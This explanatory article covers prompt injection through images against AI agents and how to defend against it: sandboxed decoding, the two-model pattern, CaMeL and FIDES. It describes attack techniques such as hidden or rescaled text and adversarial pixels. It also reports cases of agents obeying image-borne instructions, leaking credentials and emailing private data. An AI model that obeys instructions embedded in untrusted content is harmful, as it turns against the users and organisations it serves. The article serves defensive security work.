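# Isolating the analysis of untrusted images from an AI system's main context

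## How an image can give instructions to an AI system

In isolated image analysis, one component of an AI system examines images from unknown senders, and another, which never sees the images, acts for the user. This design addresses a weakness in vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Such a model can read a photographed receipt or a screenshot nearly as well as typed words, and if somebody has written an instruction on the receipt, the model may follow it. This matters more now that companies connect the models to mailboxes, files and payment systems than it did when the models only described pictures.

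### From pixels to tokens

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of one, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. A picture has no words to look up, so a vision-language model needs an extra stage to produce vectors from it. In the most common design, software first resizes the picture, a step that attackers can exploit with images whose writing appears only after shrinking. The software then cuts the picture into small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A neural network called the vision encoder computes a vector for each square, taking the other squares into account. A smaller network then converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words.

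The results are image tokens. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14, gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them, though many models merge neighbouring tokens to save computation. The image tokens join the text in a single sequence, which starts with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), perhaps followed by the user's request, and then the image. The model applies the same arithmetic to the whole sequence. Attention, the central operation in each layer, lets each position draw on the others according to a learned measure of relevance, so the squares that show the printed word "total" can influence the answer much as the typed word would.

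The model computes p(yₖ | s, u, v, y₁ … yₖ₋₁), the probability of the next output token yₖ given the system prompt s, the user's request u, the image tokens v and the output so far. Nothing in that expression gives s or u more authority than v. Developers add markers, such as a token that opens the user's turn or a line of symbols around an attachment, and train models to give weight to them. But the markers are also tokens, and their effect is a tendency that the model learned from examples. By contrast, database software can place a customer's name in a slot that the database engine will never parse as a command, whatever the name contains. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model has no fixed grammar to enforce such boundaries, and an attacker can imitate them.

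### Agents and prompt injection

An agent is a model that runs in a loop, producing either a message or a tool call at each turn. A tool call is structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as "send email" with an address and a body. Ordinary software around the model, often called the harness, executes the call and adds the result to what the model reads next. The main context is all the text and images available to the model that chooses the system's actions. An untrusted image in the main context can therefore influence how the agent uses any of its tools.

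Prompt injection is content from an outsider that a model treats as an instruction, and it is visual when an image carries it. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, released alongside Claude Opus 4.5, defines it slightly more narrowly, as instructions hidden in the content. Hiding the instruction helps the attacker but isn't necessary. The simplest visual injection is a sentence in full view on the page, perhaps made to look like an official stamp, and it works because no person looks at the page before the model does.

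Other attackers write text that people hardly notice. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, July 2026) describes InkJect, a technique that uses, for example, white lettering on a white background. The security company DeepKeep says it works on several OpenAI and Anthropic models. DeepKeep also found that skewed lettering defeated scanners based on optical character recognition, while the vision-language model could still read it. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page on a website. The model followed instructions from an image in a public code repository and added a login system with administrator credentials for the attacker. These are a vendor's claims, and Davison gives no success rates.

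An image can also carry an attack without containing any text. An attacker can compute many changes to pixel values, each too small to see, that together change the model's output. Published success rates for this method are often 60 to 80 per cent, but Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that these figures combine cases where the output changed in any way with cases where the model produced what the attacker had chosen. Only a chosen output gives the attacker control of an agent, and it is much harder to achieve. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) explains that a harmful tool call requires a long string in exactly the right format, including function names and arguments, which is why earlier visual attacks on leading commercial models were much less successful than text attacks.

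An image can also mislead a model with false information, without containing any instruction. For example, someone could add a zero to a receipt for 48 euros so that it shows 480. A model that reports 480 has read the image correctly, and a filter that searches for commands will find none. This is not prompt injection by the definition above, and it might fool a human clerk too. It is included here because defences against embedded instructions do not stop it.

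Text that accompanies an image can give the image's instructions authority, as in Ghostcommit, a demonstration by the academic ASSET Research Group. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the researchers put instructions inside an image file and submitted it with a proposed change to a software project. A text file in the same change referred AI coding agents to the image as project policy. Human reviewers tend to read the code and skip the pictures. Later, during an unrelated task, the agent followed the image's instructions, read secret credentials and wrote them into the code in disguised form. The same Claude Sonnet model did this in two coding tools, Cursor and Antigravity, but refused in a third, Claude Code, so the tool mattered more than the model. The attack also relied on a text file that the agent was already disposed to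 trust. Someone who emails a receipt containing instructions usually has no such file, although the covering email could serve a similar purpose.

### How often models obey

*MMA-SafetyBench*, released by Cui, Wang and colleagues in October 2026, is the broadest recent measurement, with 1,083 attacks. Each begins with a harmless task involving a website, a desktop computer, a phone, a document or a video. At a chosen step, the researchers insert a forged element, such as a system alert or a permission dialog, into the model's visual input. Some of the documents are real receipts with a red "security audit" stamp and an order to leave private details unredacted and send the data to an outside address. The researchers tested nine models on the same images. They counted an attack as successful if the model chose to click inside the forged button or, for documents and videos, if its output did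 what the attacker wanted.

Across models and settings, 55.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded, but many of the original prompts made success more likely. The prompt for documents, for example, told the agent to comply with administrative notices it found there. Cui and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a neutral prompt, which removed such orders and described on-screen notices as evidence for the task. They also tried a safety prompt, a short rule placed at the top with priority over everything after it, which required the agent to refuse malicious or illegal activity. The results for documents are the most relevant to receipts.

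| Model | Original prompt (% of document attacks succeeding) | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.5 | 46.0 | 11.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.0 | 51.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| SEED-1.8 | 79.0 | 74.5 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 28.0 | 39.0 | 7.0 |
| InternVL3-38B | 52.0 | 48.5 | 17.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 28.0 | 22.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.5 | 54.5 | 21.0 |
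| GLM-4.6V | 63.0 | 55.0 | 23.0 |
| Mean | 48.9 | 45.3 | 14.1 |

The small gap between the first two columns is worrying because it means that removing the invitation to obey and adding guidance against obeying barely helped. The safety prompt helped a great deal and took only a few lines, but about one in seven document attacks still succeeded. A prompt also cannot establish who wrote the words on a stamp.

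The benchmark could overstate or understate the real risk. It scores only outputs, so no money moved and no data left a real system. But its attack images are fixed, while a real attacker would adjust them to the model and try again. Some models also look safer than they are because they miss the forged target when they try to follow the attack. On desktop tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet hit the forged target in 42.6 per cent of cases, but in 79.0 per cent it either hit the target, adopted the attacker's aim or lost track of its own task.

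Most of these models date from 2025, and newer ones resist better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, includes a test on 1,810 attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan. An attacker given fifteen attempts at a scenario has an estimated 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, against 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a success rate of 2.0 per cent within fifteen attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the document. The two companies appear to have used different Gray Swan attack sets, so these figures cannot be used to rank them.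 The figures also do not measure image attacks separately. OpenAI's number combines coding, tool use and computer use, and computer use is the only one of these in which an agent typically works from pictures of a screen.

The success rate over repeated attempts may matter more than the rate for any single attempt, because an attacker who sends receipts to a company can try again by sending another email. VentureBeat reported figures from a February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, attacks would have succeeded in nearly every scenario within 30 attempts. They still failed in about a fifth of scenarios after 200, which suggests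 that the weakness is concentrated in particular scenarios and that an attacker who finds one can exploit it again.

### Weaker orders, but still orders

In *Render Before Reading* (September 2026), Zhang and colleagues gave six vision-language models pairs of conflicting instructions, such as to write about a cat and to write about a dog. One instruction was typed and the other was a picture of text. The models followed the typed instruction far more often, from twice as often (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 300 times as often (Kimi-K2.6). The researchers used this finding to build a defence that converts untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. In tests on ten models with a fixed set of attacks, the conversion never raised the attacks' success rate and usually lowered it. On one benchmark, the success rate against GPT-5.4 mini fell from 75 per cent to zero.

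Images are still unsafe. All six models almost always followed an instruction in a picture when it was the only instruction, so the gap reflects which instruction they tend to follow when two conflict. An instruction on a receipt can avoid conflict by asking for one extra step after the user's task is done. The injection tests included such steps, and four of the ten models still obeyed between 46 and 64 per cent of the converted attacks on that same benchmark. Under stronger attacks, which combined automated search with 144 hours of work by human experts, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 97.6 to 9.5 per cent, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fell only from 100 to 97.8 per cent.

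The gap also depends on training. Developers teach models to follow instructions mostly with typed examples, and Zhang and colleagues found little sign of the gap in models that had not yet had that training. When they trained three models on harmless instructions in picture form, success rates for image attacks rose by 13 to 19 points. Training agents to operate screens could have the same side effect. The defence also does nothing for a receipt that arrives as a photograph, because the instruction is already in an image, where the defence would have put it. The sender of a photograph can also choose every pixel, which the attackers in this study could not do.

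DeepKeep's claim about InkJect seems to suggest the opposite, since its chief technology officer said that models which refused an attack in text accepted it in an image. Zhang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two. Refusing harmful content and following instructions are separate behaviors, and both are weaker for images. A model may be less likely to follow an instruction in an image and also less likely to recognize that the instruction is harmful. Which effect is stronger will vary with the model and the instruction, so a weaker tendency to follow instructions in images is not a good reason to let untrusted images into the main context.

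### Two meanings of sandbox

Engineers who propose to "sandbox" images may mean either of two things. The first is confining the decoder, the program that unpacks a compressed image file into pixels. A malformed file can exploit a flaw in the decoder to run an attacker's code. The long-established remedy is to run the decoder in a process with no network connection, no access to other files, and limits on memory and time.

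Confining the model that interprets an image is a separate job from protecting the software that decodes the file. Instructions printed in an image can reach the model through a valid file that the decoder handles correctly. The danger comes from the tools and private data the model can access, and from what other parts of the system do with its answer. Confining the model means removing its access to those tools and data and restricting what it can pass on. These measures don't help if a malformed file has already taken over the machine on which everything runs.

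### The receipt assistant

Suppose a company repays the travel costs of job candidates and visiting speakers, who email photographs of their receipts. An employee in the finance office asks an AI assistant to prepare repayments for this week's receipts. The assistant has tools to open attachments, look up claimants' records (including bank details), search earlier claims for duplicates, prepare repayments and send email. In the simplest design, a single vision-language model does all of this, with the employee's request, the records and the receipts together in its main context.

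An attacker might want a larger repayment than the receipt justifies, or a second repayment for an old receipt. A bolder attacker might want to redirect someone else's repayment to their own account, or to receive a list of other claimants' bank details by email. A false total is enough to get the larger repayment, and the assistant would be doing its job as asked. But no receipt, true or false, gives the assistant a reason to email the list of bank details, so the attacker has to get the model to follow an instruction in the image.

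## Opening the file and fixing the pixels

The first stage of the isolated design only turns the emailed receipt file into plain pixels, and it does so without a language model. It accepts a few formats, refuses oversized files and decodes the rest in a confined process that holds no secrets. It then discards everything except the visible picture and records a fingerprint of the result.

### Why decoders need confinement

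Image formats are complicated, and most common decoders are written in C or C++, which don't stop a program from writing past the end of its own buffers. A decoder reserves memory and places data according to sizes and offsets in the file. If it accepts a false value, it may write over other parts of the program's memory, an error called a buffer overflow. An attacker who controls the data written there can sometimes run commands on the machine.

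A famous example is libwebp, the library that decodes Google's WebP format. On 11 September 2023, Google released a Chrome update to fix a critical overflow in libwebp and warned that an exploit was already in circulation. Apple's security team and the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto had reported the flaw five days earlier. Google filed it under Chrome. This puzzled people because many other projects used the library, as Openwall (2023) noted on its security mailing list. A company with no Chrome on its servers could have missed the flaw if it had searched only for Chrome.

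In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) describe a more recent intrusion, which their security company, Hacktron, carried out in July 2026 and reported to OpenAI the same day. OpenAI's help forum ran on Discourse, which used a library called libheif to process uploaded HEIC images. An overflow in libheif let the researchers run code on the forum's server by uploading an image. They then used a separate flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system to get into employees' ChatGPT accounts, and reached the company's internal code through the coding agent Codex. The whole intrusion took less than 72 hours.

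Prompt updates would not have been enough, because Debian, the Linux distribution on which the forum software was built, still supplied vulnerable versions of libheif even though the fix had been public since May (Cornelißen, 2026, *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*). Discourse had a patch ready two days after the report and also added sandboxing for image processing. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* traces flaws at Slack, Meta and GitHub Enterprise to the same library. It warns that even where an attacker can't run code, a faulty decoder may leak other users' data or environment variables, which often contain passwords.

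Software that serves AI models also contains decoders. NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, lists a flaw in vLLM, a popular engine for running language models. An invalid image produced an error message that revealed a memory address, which cut the guesses needed to defeat a standard protection from 4 billion to about 8. An attacker could combine this with an overflow in a JPEG 2000 decoder to take over the server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the full attack used a malicious video link and a server running a video model, so a service that reads only photographs may not have been vulnerable to it. The flaw is still a good reason to decode attachments before they reach the model server and to replace the decoder's error messages with a fixed code.

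### Formats and limits

Each format the assistant accepts adds a decoder that attackers can target. JPEG and PNG cover most receipts. HEIC is a harder choice, because iPhones save photographs in it by default and refusing it will annoy some claimants.

The program should specify exactly which decoders the image library may use, because checking the file's extension does not enforce the list. Pillow, the most widely used image library for Python, picks a decoder based on the file's content, regardless of its name. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) reports that researchers crafted a file in the obscure FlashPix format that ran a command as soon as Pillow opened it on a server with a certain optional package. Another Pillow flaw was in how it handled filenames and required nothing harmful in the picture, so the assistant should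 also replace the sender's filename with one of its own.

Spyware makers have already exploited a mismatch between a file's name and its content. Project Zero (2025), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, analysed a camera-raw file with a .jpeg extension. On Samsung phones, a service that provides AI features scans stored images automatically. When its usual decoder failed on the file, the service tried the raw-format decoder, which contained the flaw.

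Limiting the number of decoders doesn't make the remaining ones safe. eSecurity Planet's *CVE-2026-25646* describes a flaw in libpng, the standard PNG library, that went undetected for decades.

Size limits deal with a simpler attack, a small file that expands until the machine runs out of memory. A picture of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels in a single colour compresses very well, but it unpacks to 1.2 billion bytes at three bytes per pixel. The program can read the stated dimensions and refuse the file before decoding it. That check can still miss an attack, as in Vulners' *CVE-2026-46599*, where a file of modest size and dimensions could force a TIFF decoder to unpack a large amount of data. The operating system should therefore cap the decoder's memory and running time, regardless of the dimensions in the file's header.

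### Decoding in a closed process

Dangerzone, a free program from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, is a working example of this stage. Journalists have to open documents from strangers, so Dangerzone turns each document into pixels inside a sandbox and then builds a new PDF from the pixels. *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) explains that its developers assume a determined attacker will take over the program that opens the document, so they concentrate on limiting what the attacker can do next. The sandbox has a read-only filesystem and no network connection or shared folders.

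The sandbox is a container. Containers keep programs separate but normally share one Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel bug could let an attacker out. Since version 0.7.0, Dangerzone has placed gVisor, an open-source project from Google, between the sandboxed program and the kernel. gVisor imitates the kernel for the program and makes only a small set of requests to the real one. Métaireau and colleagues regard virtual machines as the gold standard, but Dangerzone gave them up because they were hard to maintain across Windows, macOS and Linux. A company that decodes receipts on its own servers doesn't have that difficulty and could use a disposable virtual machine for each file.

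Dangerzone sends raw pixel data out of the sandbox as a list of red, green and blue values. An image w pixels wide and h pixels high takes exactly 3wh bytes, so a receipt of 1,000 by 1,400 pixels takes 4.2 million bytes. The receiving program only needs to check that w and h are within the limits and that the length matches, which leaves very little room for a malformed file to do harm. Older versions rebuilt the PDF in a second sandbox, while version 0.9.0 rebuilds it outside the sandbox.

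An attacker who controls the decoder can still make it send false pixels. This gains them nothing on their own receipt, since they could have drawn those pixels themselves. But if the same process then decoded the next claimant's receipt, the attacker could change the total or the name on it. The assistant should therefore start a new process for every image and destroy it afterwards.

### Keeping one picture

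An image file can hold more than one picture, along with data that no viewer displays. The file that Project Zero analysed contained a preview and two main images. Photographs often include a thumbnail, the location, the camera model and the orientation for display. Some formats allow transparency or several frames. Two programs can therefore display the same file differently. For example, black text on a transparent background is readable in a viewer with a white background but invisible in one with a black background.

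The confined process has to settle these questions once, by applying the rotation, taking a single frame, placing transparent areas on white, and writing out only plain pixels. Discarding metadata also protects claimants' privacy, but it removes evidence such as the date of the photograph. A finance office that wants that evidence for fraud investigations can keep the original file in separate storage that the assistant cannot open.

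### How resizing changes an image

Phone photographs are often larger than a model accepts, so some component has to shrink them. Nearest-neighbour sampling does this by copying one source pixel for each output pixel, so reducing an image of 8 by 8 pixels to 2 by 2 keeps only 4 of the 64 pixels. If those four are black and the other 60 are white, a person sees a white image with four specks, but the model receives a solid black one. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels would give a very light grey. Reducing a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750 by the same nearest-neighbour method also keeps one pixel in sixteen, and those 750,000 pixels are more than enough to hold a written instruction.

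Two other common methods, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, blend neighbouring pixels, but some pixels count for more than others, and a sender can take advantage of that. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which the security firm published in August 2025, reports successful attacks on six products or interfaces:

- Gemini's command-line tool
- Gemini's web interface
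- Gemini's programming interface, through a separate command-line program
- Vertex AI Studio, with a Gemini model behind it
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent product from another company

In the main demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking image. The reduced version of the image contained an instruction to send the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address, and the model followed it. The tool did not ask for confirmation because the default configuration for the connector to Zapier, an automation service, approved every call in advance. Vertex AI Studio had a further weakness because it showed the user the full-sized image while the model received the reduced one. The study shows that the attack works on real products, but Trail of Bits gives no success rates.

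Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the dimensions of uploads and not shrink images at all. If developers must shrink images, they should show the user what the model will receive, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. Trail of Bits advises against looking for the safest resizing method, since the attack isn't limited to the three it studied. Its strongest recommendation is that text in an image should never be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation.

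SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* lists the affected products but mentions no fix or response from their makers. A developer who relies on one of these services should test how it handles large images before assuming the problem is fixed.

### The same pixels for everyone

The 8 by 8 example also shows why checking an image before shrinking it is useless. The 60 pixels that disappear can show anything without changing what the model receives, so approval of the large image by a filter or a clerk says almost nothing about the small one. The same is true of any later change that the sender can predict, such as a crop or a new background colour. Every checker, model and person must therefore get the same final pixels, and nothing may alter them afterwards.

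To follow this rule, the confined process does any resizing itself, and the system then computes a hash of the result. A hash is a short string calculated from the data, and with a standard function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash. The hashed data should include the width and height, because the same pixel values could otherwise describe a 100 by 200 image or a 200 by 100 one. Each component recomputes the hash before using the image and stops if it differs. Some defences alter the pixels to disrupt attacks, and these must also run before the system computes the hash.

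A model provider may shrink images again on its own servers, where the company's hash cannot detect the change, so the final size has to be below the provider's limit. If a checking model and a reading model have different limits, the lower one applies. Shrinking may make faint print on a long restaurant bill unreadable, in which case the process can cut the photograph into full-resolution pieces and fix each one separately. Even a preview on a reviewer's screen breaks the rule if the browser scales it down to fit. The hash can't be used to catch a second claim for an old receipt, because a new photograph of the same paper has different pixels.

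### Text that tools extract later

The assistant may later run other tools on the fixed image, such as optical character recognition to find an invoice number, or a QR code reader. Because their output is ordinary text from the company's own software, the next component may treat it as trusted. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system in which this happens. The researchers hid instructions in the logo of an email signature, either in the pixels or in the metadata. One agent used a tool to extract the text, then passed it to another agent, which called a tool that exported secrets.

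Their remedy, from October 2026, uses a provenance tag, a label that records where a piece of data came from and whether that source is trusted. The software layer that carries all tool calls attaches the tag as soon as a decoding tool returns its output. A tool's output is untrusted if the tool is a decoding tool or if any of its inputs was already untrusted. The layer also keeps its own record of what has entered each agent's context. It blocks a sensitive call, such as a payment or an outgoing email, if the call's inputs or the calling agent's context contain anything untrusted. The agents cannot edit this record, and a cryptographic signature exposes any change to a tag on its way to another machine.

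All 24 attacks succeeded on the undefended system. A keyword scanner and a pattern-matching filter each let 15 of them through, and the tags stopped all 24. Yocam and colleagues used one logo and a very small language model, but the tags' success doesn't depend much on either, because the layer blocks the call regardless of the text's content. Their success does depend on a complete list of decoding tools. When the researchers left a decoder off the list, the layer tagged its output as trusted and the attack succeeded.

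The rule also blocks legitimate tasks. One of the three tested was a payment that used an invoice number from optical character recognition. The layer blocked it until the researchers added a logged step in which a person or a policy approves a specific value. The receipt assistant could never prepare a repayment without some way to approve individual values, because every amount it repays comes from an image.

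An instruction printed in plain view on the receipt and an altered total both survive this stage, and the hash guarantees that every component receives them unchanged. The final image is much safer to open than the original file, but a model that can send email or look up bank details should still not receive it.

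## The image reader and the planner that never sees the image

A model still has to look at the fixed image to find the total. The isolated design assigns this to an image reader, a vision-language model with no tools and no private data. Another model, the planner, has the employee's request and decides which tools to use, but never receives the image. The split comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), a blog post by the programmer who named prompt injection.

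### Two models and an ordinary program

Willison's pattern has a privileged model, which takes the user's request and has access to tools, and a quarantined model, which reads anything an outsider may have written. Developers should assume that the quarantined model could start to act against their interests at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes material between the models. The planner corresponds to the privileged model, the image reader to the quarantined model, and the interpreter is a later, stricter version of the controller.

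Willison gives the example of a user who wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then has the controller display `$VAR2`, without having read the email or the summary. `$VAR2` is an opaque reference, a name that the planner can pass to a tool without reading the content behind it. The privileged model may read an answer only if the controller can check it completely, as with a typed value such as one item from a fixed list.

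For the receipt assistant, the division looks like this:

| Component | May read | May store | May call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The employee's request, tool descriptions, names of stored results | Only its own plan | Nothing directly; it writes calls for the interpreter |
| Interpreter | The plan, and stored values as data | Every result, with its provenance tag | The tools and the image reader, where the plan contains the call |
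| Image reader | One fixed image and one question | Nothing | Nothing |

No component both reads the image and chooses an action. Willison nevertheless called the solution "pretty bad", partly because it is easy to get wrong. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner removes the protection. In the receipt assistant, an error message that repeats a few words from the receipt would be enough.

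### A plan written as a program

Two years later, Google DeepMind published a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", and described a flaw in the 2023 pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recounts an example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly delegates the search for the address to the quarantined model. But an instruction in the notes makes that model return the attacker's address, and the controller sends the document there, even though the planner chose the right action and never read the instruction.

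In CaMeL, the planner writes the whole task as a program, in a restricted form of Python, before any component opens untrusted content. The interpreter runs the program line by line, tracks how values derive from one another, and tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Before a tool call, it checks the tags against a policy. For example, a policy might always let the program fetch an email but require the user's approval to send one to an untrusted address. Bob's supposed address comes from the notes, so the interpreter would need the user's approval before sending anything to it.

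A plan for the week's receipts could look like this:

```
for email in new_receipt_emails(week="this week"):
    claimant = find_claimant(email.sender)
    image    = fix_pixels(email.attachment)
    total    = ask_reader(image, "What is the total in euros?", form="amount")
    day      = ask_reader(image, "What is the date of the receipt?", form="date")
    if not claimed_before(claimant, day, total):
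        prepare_repayment(account=claimant.account, amount=total, proof=image)
```

Suppose the first photograph shows a taxi receipt for 48 euros. At the fourth line, the interpreter starts an image reader and gives it the image and the question about the total. The reader returns 48.00. The interpreter confirms that this is an amount, stores it as `total`, and tags it as coming from an untrusted image. It does the same for the date and searches the earlier claims. At the last line, it puts 48.00 into the call to the repayment tool. The planner finished before these steps began and never receives the figure.

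The bank account comes from the company's own records, so forging a claimant's email address only causes the company to prepare a repayment to the real claimant. An instruction on the receipt to email out a list of bank details also fails. It may influence the image reader, but the reader can only return an answer to the question, and no line of the program sends email. Adding a zero to the total on the receipt still works, because the program receives the false total from the image reader.

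### Control-flow integrity

This design guarantees control-flow integrity, which Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) define as the property that the planner alone fixes which functions run, in what order and under what conditions. Every run follows a path through a program that existed before the assistant opened an image. The path can differ between receipts, since the loop repeats once per email and the `if` can go either way.

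The guarantee holds because the planner never receives the image. A single model that did the whole job would have the image tokens v in its context, along with the system prompt s and the request u. The planner computes only p(yₖ | s, u, y₁ … yₖ₋₁), so the image cannot affect the plan, even if the image reader obeys every instruction it reads. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the success rates of attacks on particular models, which are central to most of the rest of the subject.

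The argument holds only if the interpreter handles the reader's answers as data, never runs them as code, and controls every tool call. The request must also come from the employee. If the employee pastes a paragraph from a claimant's email into the request, the planner gives that paragraph the same authority as the rest of the request.

Control-flow integrity guarantees little about the values inside the calls. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that a user has told to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. If an instruction on the invoice changes the payee to Mallory, the agent passes, because an invoice with Mallory in the payee field would have had the same effect on the reference agent. If the instruction gets the agent to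 make an extra payment of £1,000 or delete Bob's email, the agent fails, because no invoice could make the reference agent do either.

A fixed plan with one payment and no deletion rules out the last two attacks. Changing the payee is still possible because the plan itself takes the payee from a document that an outsider wrote. The receipt plan avoids this by taking the account from the company's records, but it has no independent source for the amount. Protecting the amount requires data-flow integrity, the guarantee that untrusted data cannot change the choices and values within a plan beyond what the user authorised.

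### Planning one step at a time

CaMeL's planner has to plan every step in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planner choose one call, learn something about the result and then choose the next. FIDES puts two labels on every piece of data, one for whether its source is trusted and one for whether the data is confidential. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's labels with those of the planner's context. It shows the planner any field that would leave the context's labels unchanged and stores the others in variables. If the claims system returns a trusted, public status code next to text from a receipt, the planner can read the code but sees only the name of the variable that holds the text.

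The planner can query a variable through an isolated model, as in Willison's pattern, or read its content directly. Reading a receipt's text directly makes the planner's whole context untrusted, because FIDES gives combined data the more restrictive label. The policy then blocks consequential calls, such as payments, that the planner chooses from that context. For an outgoing message, a policy can require that the planner chose the tool and recipient in a trusted context, while allowing untrusted text in the body.

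With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that work with email, calendars and similar tools. Without the policy checks, some attacks succeeded against every planner Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES. The variables keep the planner's context clean enough for it to do useful work, but the policy check before each call provides the security. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES had become part of the company's Agent Framework, so developers no longer have to build the system themselves.

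CaMeL's approach seems the better fit for the receipt assistant, because the finance office can read the complete plan before it runs and the job varies little from week to week. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. Repaying receipts comes close, since the amounts differ but the calls are nearly always the same. A request to "do whatever this letter asks" is at the other extreme, because the letter specifies the actions and the planner cannot read it.

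*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats CaMeL as the far end of a range of designs. All of them follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. In a simpler design, "plan-then-execute", the agent commits to a list of tool calls and may then read what the tools return. If asked to email today's schedule to the boss, the agent fixes the boss's address before it reads the calendar. An instruction in a calendar entry then can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building agents for narrower tasks, and a receipt assistant's task is narrow enough.

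### A new reader for every image

Using a new image reader for each receipt is less convenient than using one all day, but it prevents one receipt from affecting how another is read. If the same reader processed two receipts in turn, the first would still be in its context when it read the second, and an instruction on the first could change the total it reported for the second. An attacker could then change another claimant's repayment without needing any tool.

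The "map-reduce" pattern in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues avoids this by starting one isolated model for each document. In their example, an agent looks for invoices among a user's files, and each model returns only yes or no. An attacker can get a malicious file wrongly counted as an invoice, but could get the same result with a real invoice. The malicious file cannot affect how the other models classify the other files.

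*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that old content left in a model's context is dangerous in a related case. The paper uses Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. One of its agents, Stale Loop, reads a private report and then an outsider's email on each round. The system blocks the agent from sending messages when it reads the email and lets it send again when it reads the next report. The old email is still in the model's context, so the model follows its instructions and sends the new report to the attacker. In Session Loop, the system clears the context before it lets the agent send again, which prevents the leak.

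Clearing the visible conversation may not be enough. Dongol also models SpAIware, a reported attack on ChatGPT in which a web page or document got the model to save an instruction in its long-term memory. ChatGPT then loaded the attacker's instruction into every later conversation. A new image reader must therefore start without earlier messages, and without saved memories or files from earlier readers. The interpreter can keep the earlier readers' answers because the planner's program needs them, but it should not show them to the next reader.

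### Why a written summary is not isolation

In a common shortcut that closely resembles the two-model pattern, a helper model with no tools reads each receipt and writes a paragraph about it. The main model, which has the tools, reads the paragraph and decides what to do. The helper cannot send email or make payments, so the developer may describe it as sandboxed.

An attacker only needs to influence what the helper writes, even if the helper has no tools. The main model computes p(yₖ | s, u, w, y₁ … yₖ₋₁), where w is the helper's summary and depends on the image. An instruction on the receipt can make the helper repeat it in the summary, which the main model then reads. Getting an injection past two models is harder than getting it past one, but Willison warned in 2023 that a determined attacker could write one that works through such a chain.

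The summary may even strengthen the instruction by turning a picture of words into typed text. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested usually favoured typed text over an image when the two conflicted. The main model may also trust a paragraph more if it appears to come from another model in the same system.

A summary is acceptable if only its name reaches the planner. The planner can write a line that displays `summary` to the employee, and the interpreter fills in the text when it runs that line. The employee then reads words that an outsider may have influenced, so the display should show plain text without links or remote images. Merely loading a remote image can leak private data if the image's address contains that data.

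### Marking text instead of separating it

Separation takes work, so developers often prefer to leave untrusted content in the main context and mark it as untrusted. OpenAI's published rules for its models seem to encourage this, since they give the system prompt more authority than the user's messages and give tool results none.

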